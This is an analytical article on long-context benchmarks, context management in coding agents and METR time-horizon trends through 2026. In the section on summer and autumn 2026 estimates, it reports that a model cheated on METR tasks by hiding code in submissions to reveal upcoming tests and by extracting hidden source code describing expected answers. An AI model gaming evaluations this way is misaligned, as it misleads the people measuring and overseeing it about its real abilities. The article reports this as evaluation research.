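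Scores fell with Opus 4.7, from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256K tokens and from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million, according to devtake's *Claude Opus 4.7 is here, and the long-context benchmarks got worse*. These drops are far too large to be noise. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 2* reports the same fall at 256K from Anthropic's own documentation, and OpenAI's April table has the same two scores for Opus 4.7.

Opus 4.7's new tokenizer, which splits the same English text into about 35% more tokens, can explain only part of the model's 33-point drop at 256K. If the test texts stayed the same, an input of 256,000 tokens would have grown to about 346,000. But Opus 4.6 still scored at least 76% on inputs of up to a million tokens, so the extra length alone should not have caused such a large drop.

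Anthropic had been phasing out MRCR in favour of GraphWalks, objecting that MRCR piles up distractors to trick the model, which is unlike the way people use long inputs. Opus 4.7 did improve on GraphWalks BFS. thezvi reports that it scores 58.6% for 256K–1M tokens, while OpenAI lists Opus 4.6 at 41.2% for a million tokens.

That defence is only partly convincing. A coding agent's history may contain five versions of the same file, and the agent has to work from the latest one. MRCR tests a very similar skill. The fall may not matter to someone who asks questions about a single contract, but devtake reports a sensible warning from Constellation Research that teams with document-search or research agents should compare the two models before switching.

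Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on MRCR v2 than the 74.0% GPT-5.5 reached three months later, so the claim on SoylentNews that GPT-5.5 had the best result is wrong. Opus 4.6's successor lost this ability to handle long inputs, so a newer version of a model isn't necessarily better at it.

### GraphWalks and Gemini 4 Neon

GraphWalks results rose steadily through 2026, without the reversal seen on MRCR. The table shows scores for the BFS version, except that the version used for Gemini 4 Neon is not public in the reported figure:

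| Model | 256K | 1M |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 58.6% (256K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.7% | 77.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 84.2% (256K–1M) |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 95.2% (256K–1M) |

Most of these figures come from OpenAI's April and July announcements. Argon's comes from the *Graphwalks BFS (256K-1M)* page on AnotherWrapper, a site that collects scores. That figure deserves less trust because the same page lists GPT-5.4 at 100%, while OpenAI reports 9.4% at a million tokens.

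AnotherWrapper also lists OpenAI's one-million-token results under "256K–1M", so the two labels may well refer to the same problems. If not, a score for the wider range would probably be a little higher, because shorter inputs are easier. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* gives Claude Mythos Preview 80.0% on inputs above 128,000 tokens, almost six points more than OpenAI's figure at one million tokens.

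NDTV Profit reports that Neon scored 95.2% on inputs of 256,000 to one million tokens, but does not say whether Google used the BFS version of the test or the parents version, which is much easier. GPT-5.5 scored 58.5% on parents at a million tokens and 45.4% on BFS.

If Neon's score is for BFS, the fairest comparison is with Claude Mythos 5, whose scores at 256K and a million tokens average 85%, ten points below Neon's. If the score is for parents, the best rival score is roughly 76%, from Opus 4.7. Neon leads either way, but in the parents comparison its rivals are older, so the lead is weaker evidence of progress since the summer.

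GraphWalks has the weakness that Chroma identified, because its network grows with the input. GPT-5.6 Sol's score falls from 90.7% at 256K tokens to 77.1% at a million, and some of that drop may come from having more nodes to find. But the growing network also makes gains at a fixed length more impressive, since models had to get better at long chains of lookups as well as at long inputs. At a million tokens, the score rose from 9.4% with GPT-5.4 to 77.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol in four months.

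### What the scores leave open

The best models now score close to the maximum on these tests. Mai and Attia built their 2025 comparison largely from benchmarks that still left room for improvement, including MRCR. A year later, Astra scored 100% in one length band and 96.3% in the next. That leaves little room for higher scores on eight-needle MRCR at lengths up to a million tokens, where Astra's window ends. The stated window now limits effective length on this task.

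Models still have room to improve on harder tasks, but there is little recent evidence of how well they do. *The million token models* cites HELMET, a Princeton benchmark on which most models got worse at summarising beyond 32,000 tokens. A summary draws on the whole text, so looking up one passage correctly, or even eight, would not be enough. Those results are for earlier models, and neither MRCR nor GraphWalks can show whether the same is true of Astra or Neon.

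Outside checks are also scarce. All seven results in LLM Stats' GraphWalks ranking come from the models' developers, and none has been independently verified. Independent testers could start by repeating Chroma's experiments, which separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the task. If Astra and Neon still lost accuracy when testers added only irrelevant text, their high scores would reflect better handling of particular tests, and context rot would remain a problem inside the million-token window.

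## Whether coding agents need longer windows

A coding agent can work through far more text than its window holds, because it doesn't have to keep everything it has read. Some people think this makes the stall in window size mostly harmless, because an agent that searches well, drops what it has finished with and keeps notes can go on for as long as the job takes. Others think these methods are a poor substitute for memory. They think the main deficit of current models is the lack of anything like human long-term memory, and that models have barely improved in this respect since GPT-3.

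### Four million tokens through a one-million-token window

Suppose an agent needs 400 turns to replace the payment library in a codebase of 400,000 lines, and each turn adds 10,000 tokens, for a total of four million. If the agent kept everything, it would fill a one-million-token window after 100 turns. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that tool output makes up about 84% of an average turn. In this example, that would be 8,400 tokens per turn, with the other 1,600 going to reasoning and commands.

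The codebase alone would take eight million tokens at Google's figure of 20 tokens a line, so the agent searches for the library's name and opens only the files that mention it. Sixty such files of 500 lines each would take 600,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the codebase.

A search can miss files that have to change but don't contain the search term. In an example from *StateTape* (2026), an agent edits the function load_config, and start_server, which calls it, has to change too. The task description never mentions start_server, so a search based on the description misses it. More elaborate search tools do not always help. *ContextBench* (2026) compared five open-source agents and found that simple shell commands retrieved much of the code the agents needed, while more complex systems added overhead and sometimes did worse.

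Many projects also give agents a file of instructions and background. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes several that load a folder's instruction file only when the agent reads something in that folder. This saves space in the context window, but the files may do little to help agents find the code they need. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that the files did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps an agent took to reach a file it had to change.

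An agent could instead shorten the files it reads, but editing tools often require it to quote the exact text being replaced. *Skip the Compressor* (2026) describes a model that worked from a shortened view and rewrote a line that did not exist in the file. The paper recommends choosing whole files and removing whole lines if anything must be cut.

The next step is to clear old tool results. If the agent keeps the results of the last ten turns and replaces older ones with a short placeholder, its window at turn 400 holds about 640,000 tokens of reasoning and commands and 84,000 of tool output. The whole session would fit, and the window would not fill until about turn 570. Clearing also removes outdated text, such as a copy of a file from before the agent edited it.

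If the agent needs a cleared file later, it has to read it again. According to Anthropic, clearing also invalidates the cached part of the prompt, so the provider has to reprocess the text that follows the change. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that uncached input cost five to six times as much as cached input on the models used. Clearing a lot at once is therefore cheaper than clearing a little at every turn.

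Compaction goes further and replaces the history with a summary. If our agent relied on compaction alone, it would summarise four times during the task if it did so at 800,000 tokens, and about 31 times if it did so at 128,000. If each summary kept 95% of the facts that will matter later, about 81% of the earliest facts would survive four summaries, but only 20% would survive 31. Real losses are less regular, and the agent can recover some facts by reading files again. Still, a longer window helps an agent that compacts, because it compacts less often.

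Nguyen and colleagues warn that when a summary is mostly right, the model may treat it as complete and not go back to the files. Their method, CliffCompaction, avoids summaries. It keeps shortened commands and tool results of up to 500 characters, and discards longer results and whatever remains from earlier compactions. The agent loses more information than it would with a summary, but what it keeps is in the original words.

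A summary can also contain the right facts and still mislead. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a summary that recorded an unresolved syntax error but proposed finishing without further action, and the run failed because of a syntax error. Few tools check for such problems. Of the coding agents compared in lin-guanguo's *Anthropic Context Engineering*, only Google's Gemini CLI tests its summary with a second model call.

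Notes on disk survive both clearing and compaction. Our agent could keep a list of the 60 files and tick off each one it has changed, which would use perhaps a thousand tokens per reading. *PRO-LONG* (2026) distinguishes what is in an agent's window from what it can reach through its tools, and notes keep information within reach after it leaves the window. Notes fail if the agent doesn't write down something that later matters, or never opens the note. In an internal test of search agents, not coding agents, Anthropic found that clearing old content improved performance by 29%, and that adding a memory tool brought the gain to 39%, which is about 8% better than clearing alone.

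Finally, the agent can delegate. A subagent with its own window might search for every place where the code handles refunds and report back. Two guides are titled *Anthropic Context Engineering*. One says that each subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens, and the other, by lin-guanguo, says that Anthropic recommends reports of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Twenty subagents using 50,000 tokens each would read a million tokens, and their reports would add at most 40,000 to the main window. But if a subagent overlooks a refund path, the main agent won't be able to tell from the report that the path is missing.

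### Models that call themselves

A recursive language model keeps even the user's input out of the main model's context window. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the input's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that searches the text, divides it up and calls a model on the pieces. The results stay in variables, and only a shortened printout enters the main model's window.

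For example, the input might be five million tokens of customer messages, and the task might be to count the ones that complain about late delivery. The main model could write a loop that splits the messages into 100 pieces, has a smaller model count the complaints in each, and adds up the counts. The main model's window might never hold more than a few thousand tokens.

The researchers compared this design with other methods, using GPT-5, which accepted 272,000 tokens of input. GPT-5-mini handled the calls on individual pieces. The scores are percentages:

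| Method | Questions about code (23K–4.2M tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6M–11M) | Labelling and counting entries (131K) | Comparing pairs of entries (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction while reading | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive design without calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
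| Recursive design with calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on the research questions because the documents did not fit in its window. OpenCode did slightly better than the recursive design on both the research and the code questions, so most of the benefit there comes from keeping the text outside the window, which ordinary coding agents already do. The recursive calls mattered more when the answer depended on nearly every entry. A longer window would not have helped with the task in the last column, where GPT-5 alone scored 0.1% even though the input took up less than an eighth of its window.

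The comparison is a little unfair to compaction, because the researchers saved money by using the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries. Recursion also needs a model that writes reliable code. Qwen3-Coder 480B, which often made syntax errors, scored 66% on the code questions without recursive calls and 56% with them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, long delays and runaway token use.

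Code can also replace some of the skill that long-context tests measure. In the MRCR example with the rain poems, a short program could list every request for a poem about rain and print the reply to the third. The same researchers trained a model with only four billion parameters to work recursively on the two-needle version of MRCR at 64,000 tokens, and found that what it learned carried over to eight needles at a million tokens. An agent that can run code may therefore do well on such material even if its model scores badly on MRCR, as long as the program can recognise the passages by their wording.

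### Full history against a shorter one

In most controlled coding tests, agents solved about as many tasks with a reduced history as with the full one. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks. Figures in brackets are the history lengths that triggered the reduction, where the researchers set one.

| Source | Test and model | Full history | Old tool output dropped | Older turns summarised |
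|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Lindenbauer and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6 | 73.9% | 73.3% (32K) | – |
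| Nguyen and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kimi K2.6 | 59.2% | 61.4% (16K) | 55.5% (16K) |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30.4% | – | 28.8% (16K) |

Cost changed more than success rates did. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the average cost per task fell from $1.29 to $0.61 when the agent dropped old tool output, and to $0.64 when it used summaries. The success rates in that study have a margin of error of about four points either way, so the small gains in the first row could be due to chance.

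Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning is the exception. Its success rate fell four points when the agent dropped old output and nine when it used summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues write that neither method significantly reduced success, but both of these drops are marked as significant in their table. The same model without reasoning did slightly better with a reduced history, so the best method for one setup can hurt another.

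Agents also need a minimum amount of working space. When Nguyen and colleagues lowered the limit to 8,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 fell to 67.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 50.0% on Terminal-Bench. But 16,000 to 32,000 tokens were enough for these tasks, which is at most 3.2% of a million.

A model can learn to compact well. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder 30B to decide when to compact and what to keep, which raised its score from 30.4% to 39.6%. Its 256,000-token window never filled up. Compaction may account for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers made the trained model ignore its own compaction calls, its score fell by 19.9 points with a budget of ten cents per task, but by only 1.9 points with a budget of four dollars. Much of the rest of the gain probably came from the extra training in coding.

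The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the tasks are short. In KernelBench, an agent repeatedly tries to speed up a program for a graphics chip, and a session can exceed a million tokens. Nguyen and colleagues say this is 15 to 70 times the median session on their other two tests, which would put that median between about 14,000 and 67,000 tokens. Such a session would easily fit in a window of 256,000 tokens. The results show that agents can do short tasks in small windows, but they provide little evidence about whether compaction can replace a longer window on long tasks.

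KernelBench comes closer to testing that. With a window of 256,000 tokens and no compaction, Kimi K2.7 made the programs 1.30 times as fast on average. With compaction at 128,000 tokens, it made them 2.23 times as fast after 200 steps and 3.58 times after 400. But 98% of the runs without compaction ended early, at a median of 99 steps, because they had filled the window. A model with a window of one or ten million tokens could have continued too, at a higher cost. The task also suits compaction, since the best program so far is on disk and each new attempt can start from it.

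### Work that depends on everything before it

Critics who see memory as the main deficit accept that an agent can improve at step-by-step tasks just by making fewer mistakes. They are concerned about tasks that require it to remember and learn from everything it has done. An engineer who knows a large project might fix a bug in an hour because she remembers why the code was written the way it was. An agent without that memory has to work out the reasons first, and they may not be recorded in the code.

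Both sides can cite Claude's attempts to play Pokémon. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, the agent used notes to keep precise tallies over thousands of steps, even after its context was reset. Critics point out that it also got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times. Both accounts can be accurate, because notes store counts and explored areas well, but a note about a failed strategy helps only if the agent reads it and recognises that it is about to repeat the mistake.

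Defenders of current agents reply that the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly, which would be surprising if memory were holding the models back. The critics suspect that the tasks used to measure this growth need little memory. Defenders also point out that human working memory is far smaller than any context window, but people can manage with a small working memory because they also have long-term memory.

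Longer windows might not solve the problem on their own. In Vending Bench, a test cited by Epoch AI, models running a simulated vending machine business sometimes go off course and lose large sums well before their windows are full. In long conversations, models can also give so much weight to earlier mistakes that users prefer to start again.

### How many tokens work experience takes

If an agent uses its window as memory, the length it needs depends on what it has to store. Dwarkesh Patel argues that if models can learn all they need from the text in their windows, as he says Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has suggested, then a window has to hold about a month of work. He puts a month of an employee's experience at 100 million tokens but does not explain how he arrived at the number. The start-up Magic, quoted by Willison, equates 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines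 of code.

Epoch AI's estimates show their assumptions. Its half hour of screen recording per million tokens is based on 250 tokens a screenshot. For text, it supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds 60,000. It rounds the total to 100,000. The table converts these figures to a month of 20 eight-hour working days:

| What goes into the window | Tokens per day | Tokens per month | How long one million tokens last |
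|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and thoughts as text (Epoch AI) | 100,000 | 2 million | 10 working days |
| Patel's figure | 5 million | 100 million | 1.6 hours |
| Two screenshots a second (Epoch AI) | 14.4 million | 288 million | 33 minutes |

Patel's figure would allow a screenshot about every 1.4 seconds. Epoch AI's article says about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work as text, but its own calculation gives about 35 million for a whole year. Its claim that ten billion tokens would hold eight months of screen recordings assumes recording around the clock. With eight-hour days, the same number of tokens would cover almost three years.

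A million tokens would hold half a month of reading and thoughts in text, and Llama 4 Scout's ten-million-token window would hold five months. But even ten million tokens wouldn't hold one working day of screenshots.

The larger figures apply only if an agent has to keep its experience in raw form. In a screen recording, each screenshot is usually almost identical to the next, and saving one every 20 seconds would reduce the monthly total from 288 million tokens to about 7 million. The coding tests also suggest that raw records are often unnecessary. Tool output makes up most of an agent's history, and in most of those tests dropping the older output did little harm because the current code was still on disk.

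Epoch AI acknowledges that tacit knowledge is harder to preserve, because a written summary loses much of how a person does a task. It suggests that models could use idle time to reorganise what they have recently seen, or store experience in a trained KV cache, which could hold more detail than a summary. Neither method requires keeping every raw token, but Epoch AI expects idle-time reorganisation to work best with windows orders of magnitude longer than today's.

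An agent could also keep the complete record on disk and search it, but it would have to know when to search. An engineer who has seen three migrations fail will be wary of the fourth without looking anything up. Similarly, attention in a long window can connect new text with old text without the agent having to think of a search term. DeepSeek's sparse attention is somewhat closer to searching a disk, because the model attends to only a selection of the earlier text, but it makes that selection far more often than an agent could search its files.

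## How coding ability has moved since one-million-token windows arrived

Defenders of current agents cite the growth in task length measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. GPT-4, which was eleven months old when Google announced a million-token window, has a horizon of about four minutes at a 50% success rate. By autumn 2026, reports put the best models' horizon at about a working week. Coding ability has kept growing through long periods when context windows did not, although the newest estimates are very uncertain and none isolates the effect of the window.

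### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by timing people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needs 60 minutes and another 240, the length is √(60 × 240) = 120 minutes. The ordinary average would be 150, because it gives more weight to a very slow attempt. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

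A model then attempts more than a hundred tasks, six times each, and software scores the results. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original tests.) METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability p of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.69, a value at which the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length:

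| Human time | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Real curves can be much flatter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of almost eleven. Opus 4.5 could do some very long tasks but also failed a fair number of short ones.

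The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar, since the main problem with these models has been their reliability. This is a good reason not to give a model a day's work unsupervised, but it matters less for whether ability has stalled, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

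METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, or a search through ten million words as a long one, because many people or model calls could split the work. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A model with a long horizon must therefore keep track of its own work to some extent, which counts against the suspicion that these tasks need little memory. But METR also makes every task self-contained so that a newcomer can do it. The tasks therefore don't test memory of what an engineer learns over months on one project, which is the kind of memory the critics care about most.

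### The series up to spring 2026

The table lists METR's 50% horizons alongside each model's largest context window. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January. Those for GPT-4, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's (2026) *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | Window (tokens) | 50% horizon |
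|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 32k | about 4 minutes |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 200k | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 200k | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 400k | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 200k | 320 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 400k | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 1M | about 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Mar 2026 (tested) | about 1M | at least 16 hours |

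The three January figures are probably a little high. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that flattens the fitted curve. A curve that is too flat can cross 50% at too long a task. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would lower GPT-5 from 214 minutes to 171 and Opus 4.5 from 320 to 256. Lee's figure for GPT-5, from a month after the correction, is three hours.

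The choice of tasks can matter more than that. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's first set of tasks, and moving to the second set raised it by 56%. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had previously measured. The new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were so wide that this is only mildly reassuring.

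METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, and its interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate depends on having tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much. The problem was worse for Mythos Preview, and METR now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable on these tasks.

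The 80% horizon avoids some of this difficulty because it falls among shorter tasks. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's at four hours. About four months earlier, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 27 minutes on the older tasks. That ninefold rise is far faster than any trend METR has reported. Some of it probably comes from the change of tasks and from Opus 4.5's unusually low figure, which was no better than those of older models. But even if Opus 4.5's horizon had been an hour, Mythos Preview's would be four times as long.

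#### Errors in the human times

All these horizons depend on how long people took to do the tasks, and METR timed only a few people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls them an exceedingly small and biased sample, and thinks we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark. METR itself says that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the people it hired had much less context than someone doing similar work in their daily job.

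*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to test how much errors in the human task times matter. METR leaves out failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

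If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon falls from 60 minutes to 30 and Opus 4.5's falls from 320 to 160. Opus 4.5's horizon is still 5.3 times as long. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the claim that a model can do "a day's work" much more than the claim that models are improving.

An error that varies with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR reports. Giving the harder tasks to weaker people would have the opposite effect.

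### Why the doubling times differ

Published doubling times range from about three months to about seven. The last column converts each to growth per year:

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's original paper | since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
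| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Press reports on the chart before November 2026 | not given | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Press reports on METR's November 2026 update | recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Most of the difference comes from the starting date. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), already suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. Starting the average in 2024 instead of 2019 leaves out the slower years, but it also relies on fewer models, so one unusually strong model near the end can make the trend look steeper.

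The March correction explains very little of the difference between a doubling time of 89 days and the later figures of about four months. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. Cutting the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time only to about 93 days. Adding new models and choosing different periods must account for more of the difference.

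Even a seven-month doubling time would not be a stall, because it would mean more than a threefold rise each year. No period in the table shows growth slowing.

### Estimates from the summer and autumn of 2026

METR's tests became harder to interpret in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same basic harness. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

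A model's measured time horizon can change considerably with how METR scores runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at eight-hour tasks, solves 8 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 8. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 50% if it drops those runs, and 60% if it counts them as successes. Its 50% horizon would then be below, at or above eight hours, respectively. METR said its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice, so that measurement adds little to the series.

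In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks relevant to AI research. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another required Claude to judge arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version of the time-horizon chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier set, which should help measure models that had become too capable for that set. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information in reporting that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

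If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon more than tripled in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling about every four months. This is close to the earlier pace, but the comparison is weak. The figure for Astra is rounded and comes through two news outlets, and 40 hours lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so these two estimates alone could not rule out that the models are equally able. METR's finding that growth was still exponential, based on longer tasks and more models, is stronger evidence.

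The growth does not extend to every kind of task. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In coding and mathematics, software can check answers, so developers can train models on vast numbers of checked attempts. That is much harder when success is a matter of judgement.

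### A wider measure of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. It measures general ability, so coding is only part of it. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D, roughly as 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D))), where s describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates the abilities and difficulties together.

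On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and s = 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 would score 12% and one with 160 would score 88%. On an easier benchmark with D = 120 and the same s, they would score 98% and nearly 100%. The easier benchmark barely separates the two models, but the index still does because it also uses the harder one. Combining benchmarks also lets Epoch AI compare models that never took the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests.

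Epoch AI's index gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Differences between scores are meaningful on this scale, but ratios are not, so Astra is not "a third better" than GPT-4. Scores also change slightly between editions of the index, because new results change the estimates for old models. OpenAI's o1, for example, scores 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another.

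The top score rose by at most about 41 points, or 16 a year, between February 2024, when Google announced a one-million-token context window, and September 2026. This estimate uses GPT-4's score as the starting point, so the rise would be somewhat smaller if another model had already passed GPT-4 by February 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google at a million tokens in March 2026, too recently for a good estimate of the pace since then. The top score rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, again about 16 a year. Assuming a steady pace, interpolation puts about 8 of those points in the six months after March. If the index had stopped rising in March, all 17 points would have come in the seven months before, at 29 a year, about twice the usual rate.

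The newer models Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead on the index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's version, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't prove that progress has accelerated.

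The index and the time horizon also agree fairly well on pace. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, growth of 14 to 16.4 points a year would double the horizon every 3.7 to 4.3 months. The rule comes from models METR has measured, so this only checks that the two measures are consistent and does not extend the horizon series to new models.

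General ability may not have sped up as much as coding ability. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned against generalising from them. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

### When the window stays the same

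Anthropic's flagship models kept a standard window of 200,000 tokens from Claude 2.1 in November 2023 through Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Only the million-token betas for Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 went further. In the last nine months of that period, the horizon rose 5.3-fold, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. Even if the March correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20% and left the older model's unchanged, the rise was still more than fourfold. A longer window cannot have caused it, because both models had the same standard window.

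GPT-5 had twice the context window of Opus 4.5 but a shorter time horizon, at 214 minutes compared with 320. Opus 4.5 came out three months later, and with a doubling every four months, the horizon would have grown from 214 minutes to about 360 in that time. Opus 4.5 was therefore close to the trend despite its smaller window.

OpenAI's own records cover the period since its flagship reached a million tokens. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents complete research tasks for its staff without help:

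| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's flagship had a stated window of about a million tokens in both months. The figures don't come from a fixed test, and OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The table understates the progress if staff moved on to harder tasks within each band, and overstates it if they learned which tasks the agents could manage. Naam reads the company's data as bad news for forecasters, because at 80% success the task length grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest, though it still grew.

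Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it called that share very uncertain. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the result. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

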